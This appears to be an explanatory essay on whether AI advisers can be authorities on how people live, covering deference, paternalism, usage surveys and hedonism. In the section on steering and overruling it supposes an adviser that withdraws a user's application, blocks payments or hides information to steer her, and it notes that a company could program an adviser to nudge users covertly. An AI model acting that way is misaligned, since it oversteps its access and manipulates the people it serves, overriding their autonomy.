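# Paternalism and the authority of AI advisers over how people live

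## What does it mean to say that a machine knows better than you how to live?

An AI adviser is an AI system that tells a person what to believe or do about their own life but leaves them to act. Many people now use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude this way, asking whether to leave a job, end a relationship or move to another country. Erler and Müller (2023), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, describe AI advisers as the next step after tools like GPS and take seriously the prospect of later systems that reason about such matters better than any human expert. That prospect revives old problems in moral and political philosophy about when people should trust another's judgement over their own and when help becomes interference.

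Ana is 45, has a secure job as an accountant, and is thinking of retraining as a nurse. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates her satisfaction with her present life at 6 and expects it to be 7 as a nurse. Her AI adviser predicts 5, based on records of people like her who changed career in middle age. If satisfaction is all that counts, retraining is the better choice if Ana's forecast is right, but not if the adviser's is.

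Grant that the adviser is the better forecaster. It is easy to slide from there to the conclusion that Ana ought to stay in accounting, and then to the thought that the adviser would do her a favour by keeping her out of nursing school. That slide runs through four separate claims:

1. The adviser predicts better than Ana how satisfied she would be as a nurse.
2. The adviser judges better than Ana what is good for her.
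3. Ana should follow the adviser's recommendation.
4. The adviser may steer Ana towards the recommended choice, or overrule her if she chooses otherwise.

Each of these can be true while the next one down is false.

### Predicting a life and judging it

A better forecaster's predictions are closer, on average across many people, to what those people later report, but they can still be far off for Ana. Suppose, to use invented numbers, the adviser is exactly right that people with her profile give ratings averaging 5 as nurses, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 1.5 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about a quarter of these people still end up above 6, Ana's present level, and about one in eleven reach the 7 she hopes for. Ana may have grounds for thinking she belongs to that quarter. Perhaps she spent two years nursing her father and liked it more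 than any job she has held, and the adviser's records don't include this. Or she may just be hopeful, as many of the people who ended up at 4 presumably were.

Even if the 5 is correct for Ana herself, the adviser may be wrong about what is good for her, because the 5 only forecasts how she will rate her own satisfaction. *Well-being* is what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, and philosophers disagree about what that is. If it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, a satisfaction score is at least some evidence of it, though the rating someone gives her life as a whole can differ a good deal from how she feels hour by hour on a ward. If a good human life lies in reasoning and choosing well, Ana might be better off as a nurse at 5 than as an accountant at 6. An adviser that ranks lives by their scores relies on its makers' answer to this dispute, and predicting the scores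 accurately is no evidence that the answer is right.

A friend with no data might make worse predictions than the machine but still see that Ana has been bored for ten years and that her boredom matters.

Philosophers call someone or something an *epistemic authority* on a subject if they are so much better placed than you to know about it that you have reason to believe what they say. This authority is limited to the subject, so the adviser could be an epistemic authority for Ana on the satisfaction scores of people who change career at 45, but not on whether she should aim for satisfaction.

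### Following good advice

Even if the adviser is right that Ana would be a 5 as a nurse and that this would be a worse life for her, it is still an open question whether she should follow its recommendation.

One reason is that Ana may be unable to tell that the adviser is right. A reliable forecaster with no visible record looks the same to her as a confident bad one. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. Ana cannot rule this out by reading the advice more carefully. An adviser can therefore be right about what is good for her without being an epistemic authority for her, because she has no reason to believe it. If she then ignores its advice, she makes a mistake about her life but does not reason badly.

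A different worry is how Ana follows the advice. *Deference* is believing or doing something because an adviser says so, without relying on your own grasp of the reasons. Ana defers if she drops her plan to go into nursing only because the adviser has a good record and told her to. If the adviser instead shows her figures on night shifts and staff turnover, and she concludes from them that nursing would wear her out, she is following the advice for reasons she understands. Measurements of behaviour tend not to separate the two. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75.6% of the people who received advice said they had followed it, a figure that includes both those who were persuaded and those who deferred.

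Whether the difference matters when the advice is good depends on one's view of what makes a life valuable. Erler and Müller mention the calculator, which gives us the right answer without improving our mathematical ability. Hardly anyone minds this for multiplication. But someone who thinks that the value of a human life lies partly in the exercise of reason has grounds to object if Ana hands over her choice of career, because she would lose something by not doing the reasoning herself, even if the answer were correct. Someone who thinks that only feelings count will see no loss, or at most a practical one, such as Ana's later regret at a decision she never understood.

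The word "should" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what is good for Ana or to what she morally ought to do. Her local hospital may be so short of nurses that her retraining would help its patients far more than it would hurt her. Or she may have promised to support her brother through his studies, and a few years without a salary would break that promise even if nursing made her very happy. Erler and Müller similarly distinguish morality, strictly understood, from what philosophers call *prudence*: the pursuit of one's own success, happiness, fitness and health. An adviser could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Erler and Müller argue that if machines ever give superhuman moral advice, they should be able to give superhuman prudential advice too, since it is not clear that prudence requires more complex reasoning. That seems plausible as far as reasoning power goes, but it leaves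 open whether either subject contains the kind of knowledge that an expert, human or machine, could have more of than Ana does.

### Steering and overruling

Finally, suppose that Ana should take the advice. She has seen the adviser's record, she has no obligations to others that affect the choice, and applying to nursing school would be foolish, but she applies anyway.

*Practical authority* is the standing to direct what another person does. It differs from knowing what they should do, and a person can have either without the other. A referee has practical authority over players who saw the ball better than he did. A doctor who knows for certain that a patient needs an operation has no standing to perform it if the patient is in her right mind and refuses. Like the patient, Ana can be plainly wrong about nursing and still be the only person entitled to decide.

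Intervening anyway would be *paternalism*, which means overriding or bypassing a person's own judgement for that person's good, though philosophers dispute its exact boundaries. An adviser with access to Ana's email and bank account could override her judgement by withdrawing her application or blocking the tuition payment. It could bypass her judgement by showing her only testimonies from nurses who quit, or by leaving the application deadline off her calendar. Bypassing is harder for Ana to notice, because she would still believe that she had made up her own mind. Plain advice does neither, since it tells Ana that the forecast is 5 and what it is based on, then leaves the decision to her.

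Intervention threatens Ana's *autonomy*, which means governing her life by her own values and judgements. It might improve her life and still be wrong. Someone who holds that only well-being matters will find this hard to accept, and can fairly ask what remains of the objection once everyone agrees that Ana ends up happier. One reply is that autonomy is itself part of her well-being, so the steering deprives her of something the satisfaction score does not measure. On this view, a big enough gain in other parts of her well-being could justify the steering. A quite different reply is that the decision belongs to Ana, however it turns out for her. On that view, even an accurate forecast of her satisfaction would not settle whether the steering is justified.

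### How many people ask

Organisations that count requests like Ana's define them differently. The definition closest to her case is in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out the conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. Roughly 6% qualified, or some 38,000 conversations. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, and careers, the subject of Ana's question, for 26%. The 6% is a rough estimate, because Claude's users are not a representative sample of the public and classifiers make mistakes.

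OpenAI's figures look lower. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, and found that only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. But a question about retraining could easily fall outside that category, and might instead be grouped with tutoring, how-to questions and creative ideas in the much larger category of "Practical Guidance". By July 2025 ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week, so even 1.9% would be around 340 million.

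Surveys count people instead of messages. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, which is one in five chatbot users. For medical advice, the figure was 20% of adults. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 27% of adult internet users in the US had used AI in the past six months for at least one social or emotional purpose, a broad category that includes amusing oneself. Of that group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters like relationships, friendships or life choices, which is about 10% of adult internet users. The match with Pew is partly luck, because the questions differ. Someone who had asked a chatbot about changing career might well answer no to a question about emotional support and yes to one about life choices.

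A fair working estimate for 2026 is that about one American adult in ten asks AI questions about how to live, and this is probably low if health questions count. The estimate doesn't cover how many of these people defer to the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

The next sections cover when another's judgement should replace Ana's own, and whether a good life is a matter of feeling or of reasoning, which determines what a better judgement would have to be about. The sections after those cover whether a machine could predict her happiness, know what she would want if she were fully informed, or be an expert in right and wrong. Later sections cover paternalism and autonomy, trials of AI advice, the design of advisers, and whether a machine far wiser than any human would change the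 answer.

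## When should another's judgement replace your own?

If Ana accepts that her adviser is the better forecaster, she could replace her forecast of 7 with the adviser's 5, or settle on something in between. On the *pre-emption view*, she should drop her own forecast, because an authority's judgement should replace your own reasons on the matter. On the *total evidence view*, she should weigh the adviser's judgement together with her own reasons, even if the adviser's gets most of the weight.

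### Authority over action and over belief

The pre-emption view comes from legal and political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is the *service conception*, on which authority is justified by serving the people it directs. According to its central claim, the *normal justification thesis*, someone normally has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by following your own judgement.

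Suppose two neighbours disagree about the boundary between their gardens. Both want a fair one, and an arbitrator is more likely to find it than either of them. But she can help only if they let her ruling settle the matter, rather than weighing it as one more opinion alongside their old grievances. Raz therefore calls an authoritative directive a *pre-emptive reason*, one that replaces reasons you would otherwise have acted on. It replaces only the reasons against complying, so on Raz's view a neighbour who accepts the boundary because he thinks it fair does nothing wrong. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's normal justification thesis gives the wrong kind of reason for authority, since a person can know better than you without being entitled to direct you.

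Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argues that the fact that an authority believes something replaces your other reasons on the question, rather than being added to them. You may treat someone as an authority if you judge, thinking as carefully as you can, that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Baril notes in her review of the book that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI adviser would not need a mind to be one.

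You still have your own reasons when this happens. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) recounts Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry and afraid of a fine, but weighs neither in deciding to stop. Likewise, Ana would still remember why she expected a 7, but she would stop using that reason.

Zagzebski argues for this position from self-trust. Nobody can check their own senses and memory without using them, so we have to trust them or live in constant inner conflict. Other people's faculties are much like ours, so consistency requires trusting those too, and some of these people will be better placed than we are. Baril doubts the step from self to others. If someone promised you a cupcake for trusting yourself, you would have no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to yours, unless you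 also had to trust him to get the cupcake. Avoiding inner conflict seems to be the same sort of reward for self-trust. If Baril is right, pre-emption needs a different argument. Lackey considers the argument from accuracy the most powerful.

### The track-record argument

Zagzebski takes this argument from Raz. It goes as follows:

1. There is a range of questions on which you make more mistakes than the authority.
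2. Suppose you make up your own mind first, and then give the authority's answer some extra weight wherever the two of you differ.
3. On some questions the extra weight tips you over to the authority's answer. There, you now make mistakes at the authority's rate.
4. On others your own answer still wins. There, you go on making mistakes at your old, higher rate.
5. So you do worse overall than the authority, and can match it only by letting its answer replace yours every time.

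Suppose Ana and her adviser each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether particular people will still be in a new job after two years. The adviser gets 80 right and Ana gets 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 44 questions, of which the adviser has 32 right and Ana 12. If Ana adopts the adviser's answer every time, she scores 80. If she keeps her own answer on 11 of the 44, with no way of telling which ones she has right, she can expect to gain 3 correct answers and lose 8, for a score of 75.

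Zagzebski also describes an experiment on guessing which light will flash next. When the green light flashes 75% of the time, people tend to guess green about 75% of the time, whereas rats always pick green. The rats are right 75% of the time, while the humans' accuracy works out to 62.5%.

Lackey replies that the rats' success does not show that anyone should set aside their own reasons. Ana could weigh all of hers and still find that the adviser's answer outweighs them every time. Careful weighing would have that result in the example above, because the word of someone who is right 60% of the time never outweighs that of someone who is right 80% of the time. Lackey also points out that some policies beat the rats' policy, such as following the authority except when you know it is wrong. If Ana could recognise three of the twelve questions on which only she is right, she would score 83.

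A defender of pre-emption can answer that if Ana can reliably spot the adviser's mistakes on certain questions, she is the better judge of those questions and the adviser was never an authority on them. This seems right, but it means that Ana has to work out where the adviser's authority stops, and she will often need her own reasons on the subject to do that.

Absurd advice raises the same difficulty. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She says you may reject this, because you trust your belief that nobody should take so many pills more than you trust the physician. Lackey objects that the instruction seems absurd only because of what you already know about pills, and pre-emption was supposed to stop you from relying on that knowledge. *Preemptive Authority*, by Grundmann, defends a version of pre-emption on which laypeople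 who receive expert testimony should not use their own reasons from within the expert's domain. That version would still let Ana ask whether a company had tampered with the adviser, but whether it would let her notice that a forecast was silly is less clear.

Pre-emption also has an odd result when you and the authority agree. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and argues that it yields problematic results, and Katherine Dormandy has criticised it for detaching people from reasons they already had. Suppose Ana had doubts about nursing because night shifts made her ill in her twenties. The adviser then forecasts a 5, which supports her doubts. Under strict pre-emption, the forecast should now be her only reason for believing that nursing would suit her badly. If she later learns that the forecast was a fraud,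 she has no reason for that belief until she retrieves her old one, so it would have been safer to keep both.

The usual answer is that keeping both Ana's view and the adviser's counts her night shifts twice, since the adviser may have already taken them into account. How much weight Ana should give her own view depends on whether the adviser has done so.

### Ana's two forecasts in numbers

Ana has to side with either the adviser or herself when the answer is yes or no, but when their forecasts are numbers, such as 7 and 5, she can choose a value in between. She can calculate exactly what that value should be if she knows how large their errors tend to be.

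Suppose Ana's forecast has a *standard error* of 2 points, which is roughly how far forecasts like hers tend to fall from the truth, and the adviser's has a standard error of 1. These figures are also invented. An error of 1 point would require the adviser to know more about Ana than her general profile, because people with that profile differed by more than that in the earlier example. Assume also that neither forecaster is too hopeful or too gloomy on average.

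Call Ana's standard error *a*, the adviser's *b*, and the correlation between their errors *r*. If Ana puts a weight of *w* on her own forecast and 1 − *w* on the adviser's, the squared standard error of the mixture is:

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

w = (b² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the weight on Ana's own forecast is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. Her best forecast is then 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4, so pre-emption is a mistake. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0, so her own forecast should get no weight and pre-emption is right.

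| Correlation between errors | Best weight on Ana's forecast | Combined forecast | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 5.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 4.5 | 0.94 |

The correlation measures how far Ana and the adviser tend to err in the same direction. With these standard errors, it would be 0.5 if Ana's forecast were the adviser's forecast with random noise added. She would then make all the adviser's errors plus some of her own, so her 7 would add no information to the adviser's 5. This is the situation pre-emption describes.

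Above 0.5, the best forecast is lower than both Ana's and the adviser's. This could happen if the same cheerful recruitment material misleads both of them, and Ana more than the adviser. Ana's higher forecast is then a sign that the adviser's is also too high.

Ana can't easily tell which row of the table she is in. To estimate the correlation between her errors and the adviser's, she would need a long list of past cases with both forecasts and the outcome, and few people change career more than once or twice. A researcher could collect such cases from thousands of people, but their average correlation might not apply to Ana, because hers depends on what she and the adviser each relied on. If her 7 comes mostly from the two years she spent nursing her father, which the adviser's records leave out, the errors could be close to independent. If it comes from articles that were also used to train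 the adviser, the errors could be strongly correlated. And if she talked the plan over with the adviser before settling on 7, or the adviser based its 5 partly on her hopeful description of herself, the two forecasts were not made independently.

Misjudging the correlation adds little to her error. If she gives her forecast no weight when it deserves 0.2, her standard error is 1 instead of 0.89. If she gives it 0.2 when it deserves none, her standard error is 1.06 instead of 1. Weighting both forecasts equally is worse in both cases (1.12 and 1.32), so someone who accepts the total evidence view but weighs everyone's opinion equally would do better to pre-empt.

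The adviser's standard error matters far more. If it is really 3 and the errors are independent, the best weight on Ana's own forecast rises to 0.69 and the combined forecast to about 6.4. Her present life is a 6, so retraining would now look better. Under the same independence assumption, the break-even point is a standard error of 2, the same as Ana's. In practice, the decision therefore depends mostly on whether the adviser is as accurate as Ana thinks.

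### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI systems. He must first show that they can be epistemic authorities, because some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them, and it is doubtful that current AI systems have beliefs. Rico Hauswald proposes a functional account, on which an authority only has to be in a better position than you to provide reliable knowledge, and he argues that some AI systems may qualify. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, groups Hauswald with philosophers who revise human-centred concepts to suit AI. Lange sides with Hauswald. He thinks the claim that some AI systems already serve as authorities is plausible enough to count against any account that requires beliefs.

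In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) deny that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions are. According to a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they do allow AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

How much this matters depends on what Ana wants from the adviser. If she wants a satisfaction score, she can use it like a thermometer, and it doesn't matter whether it believes anything. Advice seems to require more. Lackey describes Matilda, an oncologist who tells her patient Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda was away when his test results came in, and a competent colleague told her only the diagnosis. She knows that Derek has cancer, but there is something wrong with her announcing it as his doctor, because she can't answer any questions about it. Lackey concludes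 that we should regard experts as advisers who can explain themselves and respond to our concerns, and whose testimony is evidence for us to weigh. An AI adviser that could only output "5" would have the same problem as Matilda, even if the 5 were correct.

### Lange's case against pre-emption by AI

*AI Preemptionism* is Lange's name for the view that an AI authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. He thinks the view has some appeal, since AI systems do not get tired and some outperform human experts. But he also thinks that three existing objections to pre-emption are stronger when applied to AI.

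One risk is uncritical deference. Authorities can miss things that a layperson knows, but an AI system's good statistics may lead users to assume that it has missed nothing. Ana, for example, might assume that the adviser has already considered the years with her father, although she never mentioned them.

Lange takes the objection about entrenchment from Lackey. In her example, a person raised among white supremacists could carefully judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection, because those teachings shaped how she reflects. Pre-emption would then make it rational for her to believe them. Lange argues that AI systems can entrench people's beliefs less visibly, by shaping what people read and see, and that they lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal that a human is mistaken.

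Finally, Jäger and Dormandy object that pre-emption detaches people from their own reasons. A doctor who defers to an opaque diagnostic system gives up her medical reasoning and receives only a verdict. The objection fits image classifiers better than chatbots, which readily give reasons and often hedge. But a user cannot tell from a chatbot's reasons whether they produced its answer.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view with deference as the default. Users should withhold or revisit their deference under any of four conditions:

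1. **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of these holds, the user defers. This is closer to pre-emption than Lange's label suggests. Under the formula, Ana would give her own forecast some weight whenever the errors are independent, whereas under Lange's rule she defers completely until something triggers an exception. His rule may be the better one to follow, since small errors in the weight make so little difference and nobody can compute correlations during a conversation.

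Ana's time with her father is evidence the adviser did not have. Lange suggests that a user in this position either weigh the new reason against the system's conclusion or give it to the system and ask for an updated assessment. If Ana tells the adviser about her father and its forecast rises to 5.5, she should not then raise that number further for the same experience.

Domain mismatch is harder to overcome. Lange thinks that few current AI systems will easily meet the requirements for authority, which include sustained accuracy in their domain and continuing checks on it. The closest are narrow systems such as medical imaging tools that have undergone rigorous clinical validation. An imaging tool's makers can compare its readings with biopsies, but there is no obvious equivalent for a general chatbot's view on whether a particular accountant should become a nurse.

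### Recognising an authority

Ana's trouble telling a reliable adviser from a confident bad one is also a problem for Raz's account. Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that, under the service conception, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate.

Alvin Goldman took up the layperson's side of the problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two supposed experts who disagree, and lists five sources of evidence:

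1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'.
2. Agreement from other supposed experts.
3. Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials.
4. Evidence of the experts' interests and biases.
5. The experts' past track records.

Arguments are least useful to a novice when she most needs help. Ana has no experience of nurses' working lives, so she cannot check an adviser's claims about them. She can see how well the adviser handles her objections, but a fluent chatbot will do that well whether or not it forecasts well. There is also some evidence that people choose AI advisers for reasons other than how well they forecast. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers built around each participant's measured values and asked which they would consult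 on eight everyday dilemmas. The most common choice, at 40%, was the adviser that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the option those values did not favour. The experiment did not test whether any of the advice was good. Someone who picks an adviser because it shares her reasons has learned that they think alike, but they may also make the same mistakes.

Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently, as Goldman stresses. Three chatbots that all forecast a 5 may have been trained on much of the same text, so Ana should count them as little more than one opinion. A careers counsellor who has watched dozens of people retrain would give a better second opinion, even if she were less accurate than any of the chatbots.

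Evidence of interests and biases is the kind of evidence Ana can most easily get about the adviser. She can find out who owns it, how it makes money and whether a nursing school pays it for referrals. But this evidence can only give her grounds for distrust, because an adviser with no stake in her career may still know nothing about it.

That leaves credentials and track records. Credentials mostly depend on track records, because whoever certifies an adviser needs results to judge it by. Track records work well where outsiders can check the results. A novice who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether one happens. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's similar point that experts are easiest to identify where there is an independent check on who gets things right. McGrath thinks there is no such check for moral expertise.

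Advice about a career change can never be fully checked, because it compares two lives and the person lives only one of them. If Ana stays in accounting, nobody will learn how she would have rated her life as a nurse. If she retrains and reports a 5, as forecast, the advice to stay may still have been wrong, because she could have lost her old job or become bored enough to report a 4.

The adviser's record with other people may not tell her how far to rely on it. Its developers could compare its forecasts for people who became nurses with the ratings those people later gave, and this would be real evidence about its standard error. But people who retrain despite a forecast of 5 are likely to have had some private reason to expect better. Their ratings could make the forecasts seem too low, even if the forecasts were accurate for everyone who took the advice and didn't retrain. And the more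 people follow the adviser, the fewer cases there are that can show whether it was right to discourage them.

If a nursing school with too many qualified applicants chose among them by lottery, researchers could compare how satisfied the winners and losers were later and see whether the adviser had predicted the difference. This would be about the best track record a career adviser could have, but it would only cover averages, so Ana would still have to decide whether two years of looking after her father make her an exception.

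## Is a good life a matter of feeling or of reasoning?

A lottery for nursing places could test how well the adviser predicts satisfaction, but not whether Ana should aim for satisfaction. That depends on what makes a life good, which can be a question about well-being or about *moral standing*. A being has moral standing if how others treat it matters for that being's own sake. A change of career can affect Ana's well-being but not her moral standing, since robbing a miserable nurse is no more acceptable than robbing a contented one.

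Philosophers have used both feeling and reasoning to explain what makes a life good and which beings matter. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, thought that pleasure and pain determine the answers to both questions. Aristotle placed the human good in reasoning well, and Immanuel Kant based human dignity on the capacity to reason. Someone could also answer the two questions differently, holding that every creature with feelings matters but that the best life for a creature able to reason is one in which it reasons well.

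### Pleasure and pain

*Hedonism* is the theory that well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. Bentham's version, from 1789, is the simplest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, he measured the value of an experience mainly by its intensity and duration.

Suppose Ana scores each waking hour of a working day from −10 to 10. As an accountant, she gives her eight hours at work 1 each and her eight hours off 2 each, for a total of 24. As a nurse, she gives six hard hours 0 each, two hours of talking with patients 6 each, and eight tired hours at home 1 each, for a total of 20. If these days are typical, Bentham would have her stay in accounting, even if the two hours with patients led her to rate her life as a whole more highly as a nurse.

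This sum makes sense only if the hours have something in common to add up, but eating a hamburger does not feel much like reading Shakespeare. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), defined pleasure as feeling that the person having it at least implicitly takes to be desirable. Roger Crisp, a contemporary hedonist, compares enjoyments to colours, which look very different but are all colours. Fred Feldman thinks pleasure is an attitude, not a sensation. On his view, Ana can take pleasure in a patient's recovery without feeling any particular sensation.

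Sidgwick held that nobody can overrule a person's estimate of a feeling while she is having it, but that people often make mistakes when they compare it with feelings they remember or expect. Ana would therefore be the final judge of how a night shift feels while she is working it. She doesn't have the same authority when she predicts how it will feel, and whether a machine would predict this better is an empirical question.

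Hedonism is attractive mainly because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoyed it. But Bentham's method of adding up pleasure has strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a soul choosing between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which would feel faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 0.01. The human total is 80,000, and the oyster's total passes it after eight million years. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some hedonists accept that a long enough oyster life would be better.

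Feeling can also be the basis of moral standing. Bentham wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or speak. Peter Singer drew on this idea in *Animal Liberation* (1975) to argue that a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests to consider. If so, a mouse has some moral standing, but an AI adviser that feels nothing has none, however well it reasons. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, published as PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future systems would be.

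### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose your experiences beforehand, and once inside you believe they are real. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

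Nozick's 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, removes several distractions from the thought experiment. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. If you lack ideas, you can choose from a library of experiences taken from biographies and improved by novelists and psychologists. If you would miss being surprised, a random device can add some uncertainty.

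Ana could experience a whole nursing career in Nozick's experience machine, with grateful patients and pride in her work, without nursing anyone. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because we want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine gives us only the experience of these things. If he is right, something besides how life feels from the inside is good for us, and hedonism is false.

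Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. In the PhilPeople survey, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter it and 13% said they would. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality when given Nozick's 1974 version.

These preferences do not prove that reality is good for people, any more than a widespread love of money would prove that money is good in itself. The argument also needs the claim that the value of reality best explains why people refuse, and some refusals have other explanations. About a third of Weijers's refusers seemed to reject the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, and some said they had responsibilities to other people. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of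 the philosophers who chose reality similarly rejected the terms of the story or imagined things that were not in it, compared with 39% of laypeople.

### Do people refuse because of status quo bias?

*Status quo bias* is an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Nozick's readers believe that they live in reality, so they might refuse the machine for the same reason that people keep an old car. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, and then to say whether they wanted to unplug. Each of his three versions went to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

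| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. His experiment gives this only modest support. The shares of students who chose to leave the machine in the two versions without prison, 54% and 50%, differ by a single student in groups of 24. When the Internet Encyclopedia compares his results with Nozick's original, it cites only the 13% who chose to leave for prison, but people can prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell without any bias toward the familiar. In De Brigard's version people start inside the machine, so that bias should keep them there. About half the students still chose to leave when they weren't facing prison, which suggests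 that they gave some weight to reality.

Weijers tried to write a version of Nozick's experience machine scenario in which neither option is the status quo. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of about 80 students, 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original.

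Status quo bias explains only part of this gap of about 40 points. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the gap into three steps. Removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounts for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality accounts for the last 12. Only the last step targets status quo bias alone, though people may also be less attached to the status quo when choosing for someone else.

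A simpler reason to choose the machine for Boris is that he would enjoy it far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, removed this difference by telling 81 participants that Boris would be equally happy either way. This time, 73 of them chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia calls the lack of an "equally good" option a serious mistake. However, Rowland had asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference.

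A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing for reality in Rowland's version. Even someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should therefore choose reality, since there is a 5% chance that it is good for him. So Rowland's result shows that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but not how much. Weijers's result gives an idea of how much, since about half of his participants would give up reality for a much more enjoyable life. Rowland thinks many people believe that reality is good for us but that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it, which fits both results.

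People may refuse to enter an experience machine partly because they care about other people. In a later survey, Weijers found that 42% of 140 American participants thought they should accept a place in the machine. In a different group of 101, who read that their family and friends had already plugged into their own machines, the figure was 68%. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the refusals to psychological factors like status quo bias and risk aversion. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

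Hedonists also reply that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in a game or a friendship. Believing that friendship and achievement are good in themselves therefore makes life more pleasant, and people would go on believing it even if it were false. This would explain why the experience machine repels us, but similar reasoning could discredit almost any belief that is pleasant to have, including some that are true.

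The experiments leave hedonism weaker than its rivals but do not refute it. An adviser still has to decide how much weight to give truth relative to satisfaction. Suppose the nurses at one hospital are happy because its managers hide how badly patients do after discharge. A strict hedonist would have the adviser recommend this hospital to Ana without counting the deception against it. Feldman has described a form of hedonism that would allow the adviser to count the deception, because pleasure has more value under it when the thing one is pleased about is true.

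### Higher pleasures, desires and lists

John Stuart Mill tried to defend hedonism without accepting that an oyster's life of simple pleasure could, if long enough, be better than a human life. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and duration, so the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could be worth more than any amount of a lower pleasure. He proposed asking *competent judges*, people who have experienced both pleasures, which one is higher.

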